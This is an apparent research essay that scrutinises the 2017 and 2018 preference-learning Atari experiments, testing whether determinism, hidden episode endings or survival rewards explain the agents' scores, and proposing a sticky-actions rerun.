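Christiano and colleagues write that they sent the agent neither life-loss nor episode-end signals, which turned each run into one continuous episode. But they also list the standard settings from earlier DQN research that their Atari agents used, including "life loss ending an episode (but not resetting the environment)". If the learning algorithm did treat a lost life as the end of an episode, a survival reward could still have worked in the five games with lives: Beam Rider, Breakout, Q\*bert, Seaquest and Space Invaders.

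The first statement has more support in the text. Christiano and colleagues describe withholding the signals as a deliberate change to the usual environment and give a reason for it. The later list describes the usual environment. At least one of its entries does not describe what the preference-trained agents received, because limiting rewards to between −1 and 1 makes sense only for the game's own reward, not for the reward model's predictions. In the 2018 paper, which shares three authors with the first, the agents also receive neither signal, and the list of standard settings leaves out lost lives.

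Both statements could even be true at once. Researchers usually modify an Atari game by placing layers of code, called wrappers, between the emulator and the agent. imitation's *Learning a Reward Function using Preference Comparisons on Atari*, a tutorial for a later software library, applies a standard Atari wrapper first. It then adds another that restarts the game after each ending, so that every episode has the same length. If the 2017 code was layered in this way, an inner wrapper could have ended an episode at each lost life while an outer one kept the ending from the agent. (The tutorial runs on a NoFrameskip-v4 game, so it hides the endings but leaves the game deterministic.)

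OpenAI's released code does not settle the question. *Gathering human feedback* announced a public implementation, *rl-teacher*, with a reward predictor, example agents and a web page for raters. The *rl-teacher* documentation explains how to train simulated robots and refers readers to a separate project for Atari games. It does not record the wrappers used for the 2017 Atari runs.

The answer would also affect the baseline. If only the agents trained on the true reward received life-loss signals, they had information that the preference-trained agents lacked, which made their scores harder to match. If neither group received these signals, the baseline may have been at a disadvantage, because the appendix mentions a penalty for game over only in connection with synthetic labels. An agent trained on the score alone would then have had less reason to avoid losing. This problem doesn't arise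 in Pong, which has no lives and whose synthetic labels carried no penalty. The close match with true-reward training is therefore more secure in Pong than in Beam Rider.

### Deaths in the comparisons

Although the agents weren't told when a game ended, they could still learn about endings from the comparisons. For synthetic labels, both teams replaced the end of an episode with a penalty in every game except Pong. If neither of two clips contains any points but one contains the end of a game, the program would label them a tie based on score alone. With the penalty, it labels the clip in which the game continues as better, and the reward model learns to predict a low reward for whatever the screen showed just before the end.

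Pong was probably an exception because a game ends when either player reaches 21 points, so a penalty for ending the game would have punished winning as well as losing. Neither paper gives a reason.

Such comparisons may not have been rare. If a game lasts 1,000 agent steps, a randomly chosen 25-step clip has a 2.5% chance of including the end, so about 5% of pairs, or roughly 270 of 5,500 comparisons, would include at least one ending. There would have been more if the 2017 code also counted a lost life as the end of an episode. Ibarz and colleagues are clearer on this in their 2018 paper, where they describe a small penalty at the end of a game.

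Synthetic labels carried slightly more information than the score, and they came from the game's own reward regardless of any masking. One reviewer told Ibarz and colleagues that the labelling program might just be helping the agent relearn that reward, in which case the proper comparison was with an agent trained on the true reward. The published paper includes that comparison.

Human raters received more explicit guidance about dying. In the 2017 instructions, getting shot in Beam Rider or Space Invaders, jumping off the pyramid in Q\*bert, and running out of air in Seaquest were all "very bad". A clip was definitely bad if it showed even a single frame of a death, but a clip that began after the death counted as average play. The guidance covered every lost life, not just the last one, so the human labels could contain a good deal of information about survival that the game score lacks.

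An agent can legitimately learn to stay alive from raters' judgments, because the method is meant to convey a goal through comparisons, and somebody had to judge that dying was bad before the agent could learn it. But the raters had played each game beforehand and had a short list of good and bad events, most of which matched the way the game awards points, so they were not working out its aim from the video alone. The 2017 experiments with human labels are therefore good evidence that a reward model can learn a simple scoring guide from people's answers, but weaker evidence that it can learn goals that nobody could summarise in a sentence or two.

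### Random starts in a deterministic game

Neither team used sticky actions. The first paper came out before Machado and colleagues recommended them, but the second came out more than a year after. Both teams used no-op starts, in which the agent does nothing for a random number of steps before it begins to play.

A deterministic game has at most 31 openings with 0 to 30 idle steps, and at most 91 with 0 to 90. If games last 2,500 agent steps, just under three minutes, a run of 50 million steps contains 20,000 games, and the agent meets each of 31 openings about 650 times on average. The idle steps don't make the game any less predictable after the opening. Machado and colleagues object to no-op starts on these grounds, and add that an algorithm built to memorise still does well with them. They also note that the effect of no-op starts varies between games and that they have no effect in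 Freeway. They may also do little in Breakout. According to the Farama Foundation's documentation, the game is effectively frozen until the player presses the fire button, so waiting at the start changes nothing on the screen.

The agents themselves added some randomness. In 2017 the policy assigned a probability to each action, and the training algorithm gave a small bonus for keeping those probabilities spread out. In 2018 the agent chose a random action 1% of the time after a short initial period. At 15 decisions a second, that meant a random action about every seven seconds, often enough to disrupt a memorised sequence lasting several minutes. The need to recover from these disruptions gave agents some incentive to respond to the screen. But the randomness was small, and in 2017 the agent could reduce it as its policy came to favour particular actions.

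A reviewer of the 2017 paper came close to raising the issue by asking Christiano and colleagues whether the clips in a comparison differed because the policy was random or because the games had started differently. The conference version has a footnote stating that clips "almost never start from the same state". This doesn't answer the question, because two clips taken from different moments of the same memorised route also start from different states. None of the three reviewers asked about the score display or the endings, which the appendix addresses in detail.

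### What remains suspect

The games' determinism is the main remaining concern, because both teams countered it only with idle starts and the agents' own randomness. It casts more doubt on the scores themselves than on the comparison with true-reward training, unless memorising a route helps more when the reward model is accurate only along that route.

The score and the end of the game are poor explanations for the agents' success, because the experimenters had removed the score from the screen and the end of the game from the learning signal before training began. Lost lives could have helped the agents in five of the 2017 games, but only if the less plausible reading of the appendix is correct. The speedometer could also have contributed to the 2018 Enduro result.

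## Tests of determinism

The idle starts and random moves in the two papers make a game harder to win from memory, but they don't measure how much any agent relied on memory. Machado and colleagues tested this by comparing an agent that can only memorise with two ordinary learning agents, each with and without sticky actions.

### The Brute

Machado and colleagues call their memorising agent the Brute. It stores every game it has played in a single tree. The root of the tree is the start of the game, each branch is an action, and each node is a *history*, meaning the complete sequence of actions and screens up to that point. The Brute repeats four steps:

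1. Start at the root and follow the actions with the highest recorded values.
2. Now and then, take a random action instead. Do this less often at nodes that earlier games have passed through many times.
3. Add any new histories to the tree.
4. When the game ends, go back along the path from the last action to the first and update the value of each one.

The update rule is

$$\hat q(h, a) = r + \max_b \hat q(h', b),$$

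where $r$ is the reward that followed action $a$, and $h'$ is the history that results from adding $a$ to $h$. Untried actions count as minus infinity, so the value of an action is the best total that the Brute has actually achieved after taking it.

Suppose the best game so far earned 300 points from step 200 onwards. In the next game, the Brute makes a random move at step 200 and earns 350 points from there. From then on, it replays the first 199 moves and makes the new move at step 200. If the random move had led to only 250 points, the Brute would have gone back to the old sequence. One attempt is enough to show which sequence is better, because in a deterministic game the same sequence always earns the same points.

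The Brute uses a screen only to check whether it has been in exactly the same situation before. In a deterministic game, repeating a known sequence of actions always leads to the same situation. If a ball were one pixel further to the left, the Brute would treat this as a different history, for which it has no data.

The Brute's method is crude, but it suits Atari games. Machado and colleagues point out that single actions have little effect in most of the games, so the Brute can improve a long game by changing a few moves. They cite an earlier comparison, under a different protocol, in which the Brute outscored the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games.

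### How sticky actions work

With sticky actions, the action that the emulator carries out on frame $t$ is

$$A_t = \begin{cases} a_t & \text{with probability } 1 - \varsigma, \\ A_{t-1} & \text{with probability } \varsigma, \end{cases}$$

where $a_t$ is the action the agent is asking for, $A_{t-1}$ is the action the emulator carried out on the previous frame, and $\varsigma$ is the stickiness, usually 0.25.

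Suppose an agent switches from left to right and keeps asking for right. The switch comes exactly $k$ frames late if the emulator repeats the old action $k$ times and then accepts the new one. This has probability $\varsigma^k(1 - \varsigma)$, so the average delay is

$$\sum_{k \ge 0} k\,\varsigma^k (1 - \varsigma) = \frac{\varsigma}{1 - \varsigma} = \frac{0.25}{0.75} = \frac{1}{3}$$

of a frame, or about 6 milliseconds. (Machado and colleagues print the probability as $(1-\varsigma)^k\varsigma$, which appears to swap the two terms and would make the average delay three frames.) Machado and colleagues' own agents acted on every fifth frame, so they lost a whole step only $0.25^5 = 0.1\%$ of the time, against 0.4% for agents that act on every fourth.

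Such short delays are a serious problem for an agent that replays a memorized sequence of actions. Each change of action takes effect on time with probability 0.75, so a sequence with ten changes plays out exactly as memorized about 6% of the time, and one with twenty about 0.3% of the time.

Machado and colleagues considered several other ways to add randomness. Like idle steps, starting from random positions in a person's game varies only the opening. It also makes scores hard to compare, since an agent that starts late in a game of Pong can't reach 21 points. Replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones affects the whole game, but in Q\*bert one random hop can send the character off the pyramid. Sticky actions are less disruptive there, because the agent can release the joystick before landing and the old action is unlikely to continue for long.

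OpenAI's Gym, a library of test environments, had another way to add randomness, which was to make each action last for a random number of frames. Christiano and colleagues ran their Atari games through Gym but list a fixed skip of four frames, so their agents apparently did not face this kind of randomness either.

### Scores with and without sticky actions

Machado and colleagues ran the Brute and two learning agents on five games, three of which are also in the 2017 preference paper. The learning agents were DQN and one that used Sarsa, an older algorithm, with a hand-designed description of the screen instead of a deep network. Each run lasted 50 million frames, a quarter as many as in the 2017 preference paper. In the table, the first score in each cell is from the deterministic emulator and the second is from training and testing with sticky actions.

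| Game | Brute | Sarsa | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,132 → 428 | 2,098 → 1,851 | 4,687 → 4,552 |
| Seaquest | 621 → 81 | 1,340 → 1,204 | 1,397 → 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 → 148 | 723 → 583 | 673 → 687 |

The Brute lost between 62% and 90% of its score, and an even larger share of its gain over random play. In Seaquest it scored below the 108 points that random actions earned in the first Atari benchmarks. In Beam Rider, where random play earns about 363 points, its gain over that score fell from 769 points to 65. DQN's scores changed by 3% or less in all three games.

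When the games were deterministic, the Brute reached only a quarter of DQN's score in Beam Rider and less than half in Seaquest, so at this amount of practice memorising was a poor way to play either game. In Space Invaders it scored more than twice as much as DQN, so a good score there is weak evidence that an agent has learned to respond to the screen. This does little to weaken the 2017 results, because preference learning never matched true-reward training in Space Invaders.

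The experiment cannot rule out a moderate effect on DQN. Machado and colleagues ran DQN only five times per setting, and its scores in Beam Rider varied a lot from run to run. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 490 points, or 10% of the score, so the true loss could be as large as 20%. The Space Invaders result is more precise, with a standard error of about 3%.

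Sarsa's scores fell by 10% to 19% with sticky actions, and over 24 runs the fall in Space Invaders is too large to be chance. Sarsa may have relied on determinism a little. But sticky actions also delay dodges and shots, which can make a game harder even for an agent that has memorised nothing, so the fall in score is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

This controlled comparison did not include Pong or Breakout. Machado and colleagues also compared their new scores for 60 games with scores that other researchers had published, and found that DQN and Sarsa scored lower only in Breakout, Gopher and Pong. The older scores came from different protocols, so determinism may not explain the drops. But Pong is the game where the evidence is strongest that preference learning matched training on the true reward, so it would be useful to know how well stronger agents play it without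 determinism.

### Stronger agents

A better player might depend more on determinism, since an agent that already plays well gains more from exact timing. In *Dopamine*, Castro, Moitra and colleagues (2018) compared DQN and a simplified version of Rainbow, its stronger successor, with and without sticky actions. Sticky actions usually lowered the scores of both, though Rainbow seemed to improve in Space Invaders. Rainbow still outperformed DQN when sticky actions were used.

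*Human-level Atari 200x faster* (Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues, 2022) reports scores for all seven games in the 2017 preference paper. Its agent, MEME, learned from the game's own reward and was trained once on deterministic games and once with sticky actions. The scores below are from 200 million frames, the length of a 2017 preference run. The last column gives the change after a billion frames.

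| Game | Deterministic | Sticky | Change | Change at 1 billion frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 68,535 | 54,395 | −21% | −27% |
| Breakout | 748 | 521 | −30% | −43% |
| Enduro | 2,339 | 2,339 | 0% | 0% |
| Pong | 17.9 | 19.4 | +1.5 points | +1.4 points |
| Q\*bert | 96,190 | 137,998 | +43% | +38% |
| Seaquest | 577,162 | 474,165 | −18% | −22% |
| Space Invaders | 33,215 | 26,243 | −21% | −10% |

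MEME did not lose most of its score in any of the seven games. Its scores in Pong and Enduro hardly changed, which makes it less likely that determinism explained DQN's lower score in Pong. The rise in Q\*bert is probably chance, because scores in that game varied enormously between runs. The largest loss was in Breakout, from 831 points to 476 after a billion frames, but 476 is still far above the 20 to 50 points that the 2017 preference-trained agents scored.

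Kapturowski and colleagues say that MEME does not exploit determinism. They attribute the lower average to sticky actions making some of the recorded actions wrong, which interferes with the part of MEME that learns by predicting which action it has just taken. They did not test this explanation. If it is right, the same problem would not have affected the 2017 reward model for Atari, which received only screens, not actions.

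Scores in some other games fell much more than the averages did. After a billion frames, MEME's score in Centipede was 74% lower with sticky actions, at 63,793 instead of 245,892. MEME still beat the human benchmark in all 57 games with or without sticky actions, but it needed 505 million frames with them and 390 million without.

In *Beyond The Rainbow*, Clark, Towers and colleagues (2025) trained an agent that runs on a desktop computer. They followed the 2017 recommendations, which call for sticky actions. The agent equalled or beat human players in 52 of 60 games. Its best average scores during training included 110,415 in Beam Rider and 682 in Breakout, so agents evidently don't need a deterministic emulator to play these games well. Clark and colleagues did not train an agent on a deterministic emulator for comparison.

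In Phoenix, a shooting game in which the player dodges many projectiles, the finished agent's score fell from about 330,000 to 194,000 when 1% of its actions were random, and to 94,000 at 3%. The agent was trained with sticky actions, so it is unlikely to have been replaying a memorised sequence. A more plausible explanation is that one wrong move in Phoenix is often fatal, which may also account for some of MEME's losses.

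### Could the preference-trained agents have replayed a sequence?

All of these agents learned from the game's own reward. For agents trained on comparisons, the best argument against simple memorisation is that their own random choices kept them from playing the same way every time. If an agent has a 1% chance of departing from a memorised sequence at each step, it reproduces 1,000 steps, or just over a minute of play, with probability

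$$0.99^{1000} \approx 0.00004,$$

or about 4 times in 100,000. For Ibarz and colleagues' agents, 1% was the actual rate of random actions. One in 18 of those would have matched the intended action by luck, which raises the figure to about 8 in 100,000.

Christiano and colleagues do not report how often their agents departed from the most likely action, and the calculation depends heavily on that rate. If an agent departed on 0.01% of steps, it would get through 1,000 steps without a departure 90% of the time. The training settings give a rough idea of the actual rate. The algorithm added a bonus of 0.01 times the policy's *entropy*, a measure of how evenly it spreads its choices. If two actions differ by $\Delta$ in expected future reward, the policy that best balances reward against this bonus chooses the better action with odds of $e^{\Delta/0.01}$ to 1.

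Christiano and colleagues scaled the learned reward to a standard deviation of 0.05. If two actions differ by that much, the odds of the agent choosing the better one are 148 to 1, so it would choose the worse one about 0.7% of the time. If they differ by twice as much, the odds are 22,000 to 1. If they are equally good, the agent chooses between them at random. A trained network will only approximate these odds, but they suggest that the agent acts very consistently when its choice makes a large difference to the reward and quite randomly when the difference is small. The random stretches would be enough to ruin a blind replay of the kind the Brute performs.

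An agent that watches the screen can follow a routine without repeating every move exactly. In Pong, it doesn't matter how the paddle moves while the ball is at the other end, as long as the paddle is in the right place when the ball comes back. The endless volleys of 2017 suggest that this can happen in practice, since those agents also chose their actions with some randomness. Randomness therefore makes it very unlikely that the agents replayed a fixed sequence, but they could still have spent most of their time in a small part of the game.

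### Fewer situations to judge

A narrow range of play is a bigger problem when the reward is learned, because a reward model has to extrapolate beyond the comparisons, while the game's own score is correct in every situation. Suppose a Pong agent settles into a routine in which the ball always arrives at one of three angles. The reward model could be right about those three angles and wrong about all others, and the agent would still win. Sticky actions would make the ball arrive at other angles, which no rater had judged, and the agent would start learning from wrong rewards.

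An experiment on agents trained with the true reward cannot detect this problem, so DQN's steady scores are only partly reassuring. But a less predictable game would also supply more varied clips, so raters would see the other angles and the reward model could learn about them. Sticky actions might therefore make preference learning worse or better.

In *DERAIL*, Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020) built simple tasks for diagnosing problems in algorithms that learn from people, and used them to test an implementation of the 2017 preference method with synthetic labels. In one task, an agent starts in a corner of a grid and earns reward for staying at the centre. It receives its two coordinates and a list of irrelevant random numbers. Freire and colleagues varied the length of that list from 5 to 500 on a seven-by-seven grid, with 24 runs for each length.

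With more noise, the results varied less from run to run, but the best runs scored lower. The average score was highest with 50 random numbers, because too many runs went badly with 5 and even the best runs were mediocre with 500. Freire and colleagues conclude that randomness makes training more stable but the true reward harder to recover.

One proposed explanation for the instability is that the comparisons lack variety. If the agent comes across a good situation that no comparison has covered, the reward model's prediction for it is close to a random guess, and probably lower than its prediction for a fairly good situation that comparisons have covered. The agent then learns to avoid the new situation, so it supplies no further clips that could correct the reward model. Noise interrupts this cycle by making the agent's behaviour more varied.

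As a remedy, Freire and colleagues made 10% of the agent's actions random while recording its behaviour for comparison. Across their tasks, the agents did about as well as before or substantially better. This method resembles sticky actions more than the grid experiment does, because random actions change what happens in the clips, whereas random numbers in the observations change only what the agent perceives. But the agent itself produced the randomness, and only in the recorded behaviour, and the tasks were far simpler than an Atari game. The experiments suggest that added randomness could help preference learning, but they don't show how much it would help or harm an agent playing Breakout.

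### An experiment that would settle it

A limited search found no published rerun of preference learning on Atari with sticky actions. The experiment would not be difficult. It would require training agents on the true reward and on synthetic labels, in each case with and without sticky actions, for each of the seven games. Everything else should stay as it was in 2017, including the covered score, the hidden episode endings and the 5,500 comparisons.

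Let $G$ be an agent's average gain over random play. The quantity of interest is

$$\rho = \frac{G_{\text{learned, sticky}} \,/\, G_{\text{learned, deterministic}}}{G_{\text{true, sticky}} \,/\, G_{\text{true, deterministic}}}.$$

The numerator of $\rho$ is the share of its gain that preference learning keeps when the game becomes unpredictable. Dividing by the same share for true-reward training corrects for the possibility that sticky actions make the game harder in general. If true-reward agents keep 90% of their gain and preference-trained agents keep 45%, $\rho$ is 0.5, and determinism was giving preference learning a large advantage beyond any it gave true-reward training. If both groups keep 90%, $\rho$ is 1, and the worry about narrow play has little support in that game.

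Five runs per group would be enough to detect an effect as large as a halving. DQN's scores in Beam Rider had a standard deviation of about 17% of their average in Machado and colleagues' experiment. If all four groups varied by that much, the standard error of $\ln \rho$ with $n$ runs per group would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{4 \times 0.17^2}{n}} = \frac{0.34}{\sqrt{n}},$$

which is 0.15 for five runs, against the 0.69 that corresponds to a halving. Detecting a 20% loss reliably would take about 18 runs per group, and more if agents trained on comparisons vary more than DQN does.

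Christiano and colleagues estimated that a single Atari run cost about $25 in computing. Four groups of five runs on each of seven games come to 140 runs, or about $3,500 at that price.

The same runs would also test for narrow play more directly. Researchers could stop updating the reward models from the deterministic games and have them predict the answers to comparisons between clips from the sticky games. A reward model that had learned only one routine would do much worse on those clips than on clips from the deterministic games, even if the agent trained with it had scored well.

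## Tests of what episode endings give away

Most Atari games end because the player has failed. The episode-end signal therefore gives a learning algorithm some information about good play, even if nobody has compared any clips. Between 2018 and 2020, several groups measured how well an agent can play with that information and little else.

### What an ending is worth

Suppose a reward model has learned nothing and predicts a reward of 1 at every step. With the usual discount factor of 0.99, an agent that survives for $n$ steps collects

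$$1 + 0.99 + \dots + 0.99^{n-1} = 100\,(1 - 0.99^n).$$

Surviving for 10 steps is worth 9.6, surviving for 100 steps is worth 63, and playing forever is worth 100. Any action that postpones the ending raises the total, so the agent learns to avoid dying. Without the end signal, every action is worth 100, and the agent learns nothing.

A survival reward mostly teaches an agent to avoid immediate danger, such as an incoming shot. The agent loses 90 of a possible 100 in reward if the episode ends in 10 steps, and 37 if it ends in 100 steps, or about seven seconds. It loses less than 1 if the episode ends in 500 steps, or about half a minute, so it has almost no reason to prepare for a danger that far off.

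The sign of a constant reward determines whether the agent tries to prolong the game or end it. If the model predicts −1 at every step, losing after 10 steps gives a discounted return of −9.6, while playing forever gives −100. As Burda and colleagues point out, the agent therefore tries to finish the game as fast as it can.

### Agents rewarded only for staying alive

The most useful test used the same seven games as the 2017 preference paper. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) introduced D-REX, which produces its own comparisons. It trains a network to imitate a mediocre player, then replaces a growing share of the network's actions with random ones. It ranks noisier play lower, on the assumption that it is worse, and fits a reward model to these rankings, much as the 2017 method fits one to raters' answers.

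Brown and colleagues passed the predicted rewards through a sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, before giving them to the learning algorithm. Every step therefore earned a positive reward, so the agents might have been learning only to stay alive. To check this, the researchers trained other agents with a reward of +1 per step and no other information about the task.

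The table shows the results beside scores from runs with 5,500 comparisons in the 2017 experiments, which Ibarz and colleagues list for six of the games. These scores appear to come from synthetic labels, because runs with human labels scored well in Enduro and badly in Q\*bert.

| Game | Survival reward only | D-REX | Preferences, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 5,584 | 7,220 | 10,000 |
| Breakout | 69 | 95 | 20 |
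| Enduro | 0 | 248 | 0 |
| Pong | −5.3 | −9.5 | 20 |
| Q\*bert | 17,074 | 22,544 | 13,000 |
| Seaquest | 1 | 801 | 1,200 |
| Space Invaders | 624 | 1,123 | Not listed |

In Beam Rider, Breakout, Q\*bert and Space Invaders, agents trained on the survival reward alone achieved between 56% and 77% of D-REX's score. In Beam Rider and Space Invaders, they also played about as well as agents trained on the game's own score, even though they received no reward for hitting targets. Machado and colleagues' DQN agents, which learned from the game's score for the same 50 million frames, averaged 4,687 points in Beam Rider and 673 in Space Invaders. The survival agents had a slight advantage in this comparison because Brown and colleagues used a newer learning algorithm and reported the best of three runs.

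In Enduro and Seaquest, agents learned nothing useful from the survival reward. Brown and colleagues explain that in both games a player can do nothing and the episode will continue indefinitely. The Seaquest agent scored one point, far below random play.

The Q\*bert scores call for some caution because D-REX's agent exploited a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points. The survival agent may have found it too, which would explain how it scored over 17,000 without any reason to change the colour of a cube.

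D-REX beat the survival reward in every game except Pong, so its reward models had learned to reward more than staying alive. But in early versions, the reward model often gave a small positive reward for survival alone, as the sceptics worry, and the agent sometimes sat at the start screen collecting it instead of playing. Brown and colleagues fixed this by adding recordings of a player doing nothing and ranking them below all the others.

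### When comparisons leave the sign to chance

Freire and colleagues isolated the problem in two of their diagnostic tasks. In both, the agent can move back and forth between two states for up to ten steps or enter a third state, which ends the episode. Every step earns +1 in EarlyTerm+, so the agent should keep going, and −1 in EarlyTerm−, so it should end the episode as soon as possible.

An implementation of the 2017 preference method produced anything from random to perfect play over 15 runs. The results varied because the Bradley-Terry model leaves a constant in the reward undetermined. In both tasks, all clips of the same length have the same total reward, so every comparison is a tie. A reward model that predicts the same number everywhere fits those ties perfectly, whether the number is positive or negative. The reward model therefore kept its random initial reward, which determined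 whether the agent stayed or left.

Other methods failed more predictably. *Generative adversarial imitation learning* (GAIL) rewards an agent for behaviour that a second network cannot distinguish from an expert's. Of the three implementations Freire and colleagues tested, two matched the expert in EarlyTerm+ and did worse than random play in EarlyTerm−, and the third did the reverse. A researcher who tested only one task could easily have concluded that one implementation was excellent and another broken.

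Hiding the end-of-episode signal and including the penalty in the synthetic labels partly protected the 2017 and 2018 agents from this. Shifting the predicted rewards to an average of zero also helped, because it turns a constant reward into no reward.

The shift to zero gives only partial protection. Ibarz and colleagues averaged the reward over all the clips that raters had compared so far, including clips from the agent's clumsy early play. As the agent improves, its current play should earn more than that average, so ordinary steps earn a positive reward again. If the endings had reached the learning algorithm, the reward for surviving would have grown during training.

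### Why one library refuses episodes of different lengths

The developers behind the imitation software library, whose Atari tutorial hides game endings, consider varying episode lengths a serious flaw in a test. They argue in the documentation that the ending condition reveals a lot about the reward because somebody has to design it by hand for each task. They give the standard examples of CartPole, where an episode ends when a pole balanced on a cart falls, and MountainCar, where it ends when a car reaches the top of a hill. An algorithm can solve either task by learning only the sign of the reward, which is positive for CartPole and negative for MountainCar.

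The library therefore stops with an error by default if a user tries to train GAIL or a preference-based method on episodes of varying length. It doesn't check this for methods that copy an expert one action at a time, because they never add up rewards over an episode and so cannot exploit its length. Some algorithms correct a bias towards rewards of one sign, but according to the imitation documentation, they only let every method exploit the endings equally.

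Users can switch the check off, and the documentation lists three situations where that may be reasonable. Two are studying the bias itself and checking that code runs. The third is a task with a trivial ending condition but a complex goal, such as having a robot solve a Rubik's cube without falling over. In that case, researchers should disclose that the endings may have helped.

Breakout would be a poor candidate for the third exception, because keeping the ball in play is most of the game. Montezuma's Revenge would be a better one, since an agent can survive for a long time without making progress. The library's developers cite the 2017 paper as an example of good practice. They quote its explanation that, when an agent's episodes have a fixed length, "human feedback provides its only guidance about what it ought to do".

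Lost lives can affect results in the same way, even when the agent also receives the true score. Clark and colleagues trained their desktop agent on three Atari games with and without a signal that treated each lost life as the end of an episode for learning purposes, while the game carried on. They concluded that results with the signal are "invalid for comparison" with results without it. An agent trained on comparisons has less information about the task, so a life-loss signal could affect its results even more. The contradictory statements about lost lives in the 2017 appendix are therefore a concern.

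### Curiosity without an end signal

An agent can have an incentive to avoid restarts even without an end signal. Burda and colleagues trained agents on 48 Atari games using a *curiosity* reward, without the score or an end signal. A second network predicted, in compressed form, what the screen would look like after each action, and the agent's reward was the size of the prediction error. The agent therefore seeks out situations that the network cannot yet predict.

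The agents collected more points than random play in 70% to 75% of the games, depending on how the network compressed the screen. In some games they scored about as well as agents trained on the true reward. Burda and colleagues show the scores for individual games only as learning curves, which rules out an exact comparison with the 2017 results, but they describe two of the seven games in detail.

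In Breakout, each brick that disappears leaves a more complicated pattern, which is harder to predict. Losing the last life brings back the full wall, which the agent has seen many times. A curious agent therefore keeps the ball in play and scores points as a by-product.

In Pong, games became longer while the score levelled off, because the agent had learned to keep rallies going instead of winning them. When two curious agents played each other, the rallies lasted so long that the emulator began cycling through background colours and stopped responding to the players.

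Curiosity can also lead an agent away from points. In Atlantis and Ice Hockey, the curious agents sometimes did worse than random play.

These results show that an agent can learn to avoid dying even when the end signal is withheld. However, the 2017 agents had no curiosity reward, and their learned reward probably discouraged exploration. The restart could still have deterred them from dying if the reward model had learned from the comparisons to give the opening screen a low reward, but then the agents would have been using the raters' information, as intended.

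### Too few sensible goals?

Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity works so well because game designers arrange challenges to lead players forward. *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2021) uses this to argue against Atari as a test of learning from human feedback. It argues that tasks designed to be hard for reinforcement learning may be poor tests of this, because the environment itself may reveal the desired behaviour.

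Its other example is Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that is supposed to hop forwards. Another group had set up GAIL so that the agent received the same reward at every step, whatever it did. The agent still scored 1,000, about a third of an expert's score. Hopper gives a point for each step on which the robot stays upright, for up to 1,000 steps, so a robot can earn this score by standing still. (This does not undermine the robot results in the 2017 paper, where the simulation carried on after a fall.)

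Rohin Shah, one of the competition's organisers, put the objection more simply in his newsletter. In Pong, a player either hits the ball back or loses, so there are few other goals an agent could reasonably have. A test of whether an algorithm can learn what people want should use a setting with many possible goals. The competition therefore used Minecraft, with tasks such as building a waterfall and taking a scenic picture of it, and people judged the results.

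Shah also objects that researchers tune their algorithms using the true reward, which would not exist in a real application. Ibarz and colleagues may have done this in their 2018 paper. They chose the scale of the predicted rewards by experiment and report that training is very sensitive to it. If they judged those experiments by the game score, they used information that the raters had not supplied.

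The objection about goals is persuasive for Pong and Breakout, where hitting the ball is nearly the only thing to do. It is less persuasive for Enduro, where the researchers taught an agent to drive level with the other cars, a goal that neither the score nor survival nor curiosity favours. Atari games therefore allow more goals than their scoring systems reward, but experimenters rarely ask for them. A reader of Shah's newsletter proposed another, a version of Breakout in which the player must break some bricks and spare others, so that an agent that merely stayed alive would do badly.

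The games in which preferences alone failed are a weaker reply to sceptics. Without recordings of expert play, the agents of Ibarz and colleagues made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye, which shows that an agent can't always work out the goal from an Atari game itself. But a sceptic could say that we should expect these failures if the method works only where the environment helps. The failures don't settle the matter, because the comparisons in these games contained almost no information that any method could use.

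Seaquest is better evidence that the agents learned more than how to survive. An agent rewarded only for surviving scores one point there, but the 2017 agents scored 800 with 3,300 comparisons and 1,200 with 5,500. D-REX also learned to play Seaquest and Enduro from rankings.

### What hiding the endings cost in Seaquest

Hiding episode endings makes a test cleaner but can make a game harder to learn, as it did for the 2018 Seaquest agents that never surfaced for air.

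Suppose a submarine earns a reward of $g$ per step by shooting and is about to run out of air. Surfacing takes 30 steps, or two seconds, during which it earns nothing. It could instead keep shooting for those 30 steps and then die. With a discount factor of 0.99, the first 30 steps of shooting are worth $26g$ and everything after them is worth $74g$.

| Choice | With the end signal | Without it |
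|---|---|---|
| Surface, then continue | $74g$ | $74g$ |
| Keep shooting, then die | $26g$ | $100g$ |

With the signal, surfacing is clearly better, even if dying carries no penalty. Without it, the agent's expected rewards resume as soon as the game restarts, so dying doesn't reduce them, while surfacing takes two seconds away from shooting. A penalty $p$ at the end of the game, discounted over 30 steps, lowers the value of dying to $100g - 0.74p$. Surfacing is then better only if $p$ exceeds about $35g$, which is more than two seconds' worth of shooting.

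Ibarz and colleagues used a small penalty, and the agent's failure to surface limited its score in every version of their experiment, including those with expert recordings.

A larger penalty might have taught the agent to surface while keeping the endings hidden. Restoring the end signal would also have helped, but then nobody could have told how much of the agent's skill came from the comparisons. In Seaquest, at least, this ambiguity would be small, because a survival reward alone is useless there.

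### How much survival could explain, game by game

The agents that Brown and colleagues trained on survival alone must have received the episode endings in some form, since agents can't learn from a constant reward without them. Their scores therefore estimate how much the 2017 agents could have gained if information about the endings had reached them unintentionally.

Survival is a poor explanation for the Pong results. The 2017 agents scored 20 out of a possible 21, winning almost every point. An agent trying to prolong the game has no reason to win points quickly, and neither the survival agent nor the curious agents did so. The synthetic labels for Pong also carried no penalty for endings, so the agents could not have learned to avoid them from the comparisons.

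Surviving alone earns one point in Seaquest and none in Enduro, so it cannot explain the results in either game. The only good Enduro result of 2017 came from raters who rewarded progress towards overtaking rather than staying in the game.

In Breakout and Q\*bert, a reward for survival could in principle explain all of the 2017 agents' performance, because agents trained to survive scored higher with a quarter of the practice. But this result also suggests that episode endings did not leak useful information to the 2017 agents. With a working survival reward, those agents should have scored well over 20 points in Breakout, and the one trained on human labels should have completed more than part of the first level in Q\*bert. This evidence is not conclusive, because the two groups used different learning algorithms.

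**Beam Rider** is harder to judge. Measured from a random-play score of 363 points, the survival agent achieved 54% of the 2017 agents' gain, so a leak from episode endings could have mattered a good deal. A milder possibility is that the reward model learned from the comparisons to recognise an approaching death and little else, in which case the agent would still have learned from feedback.

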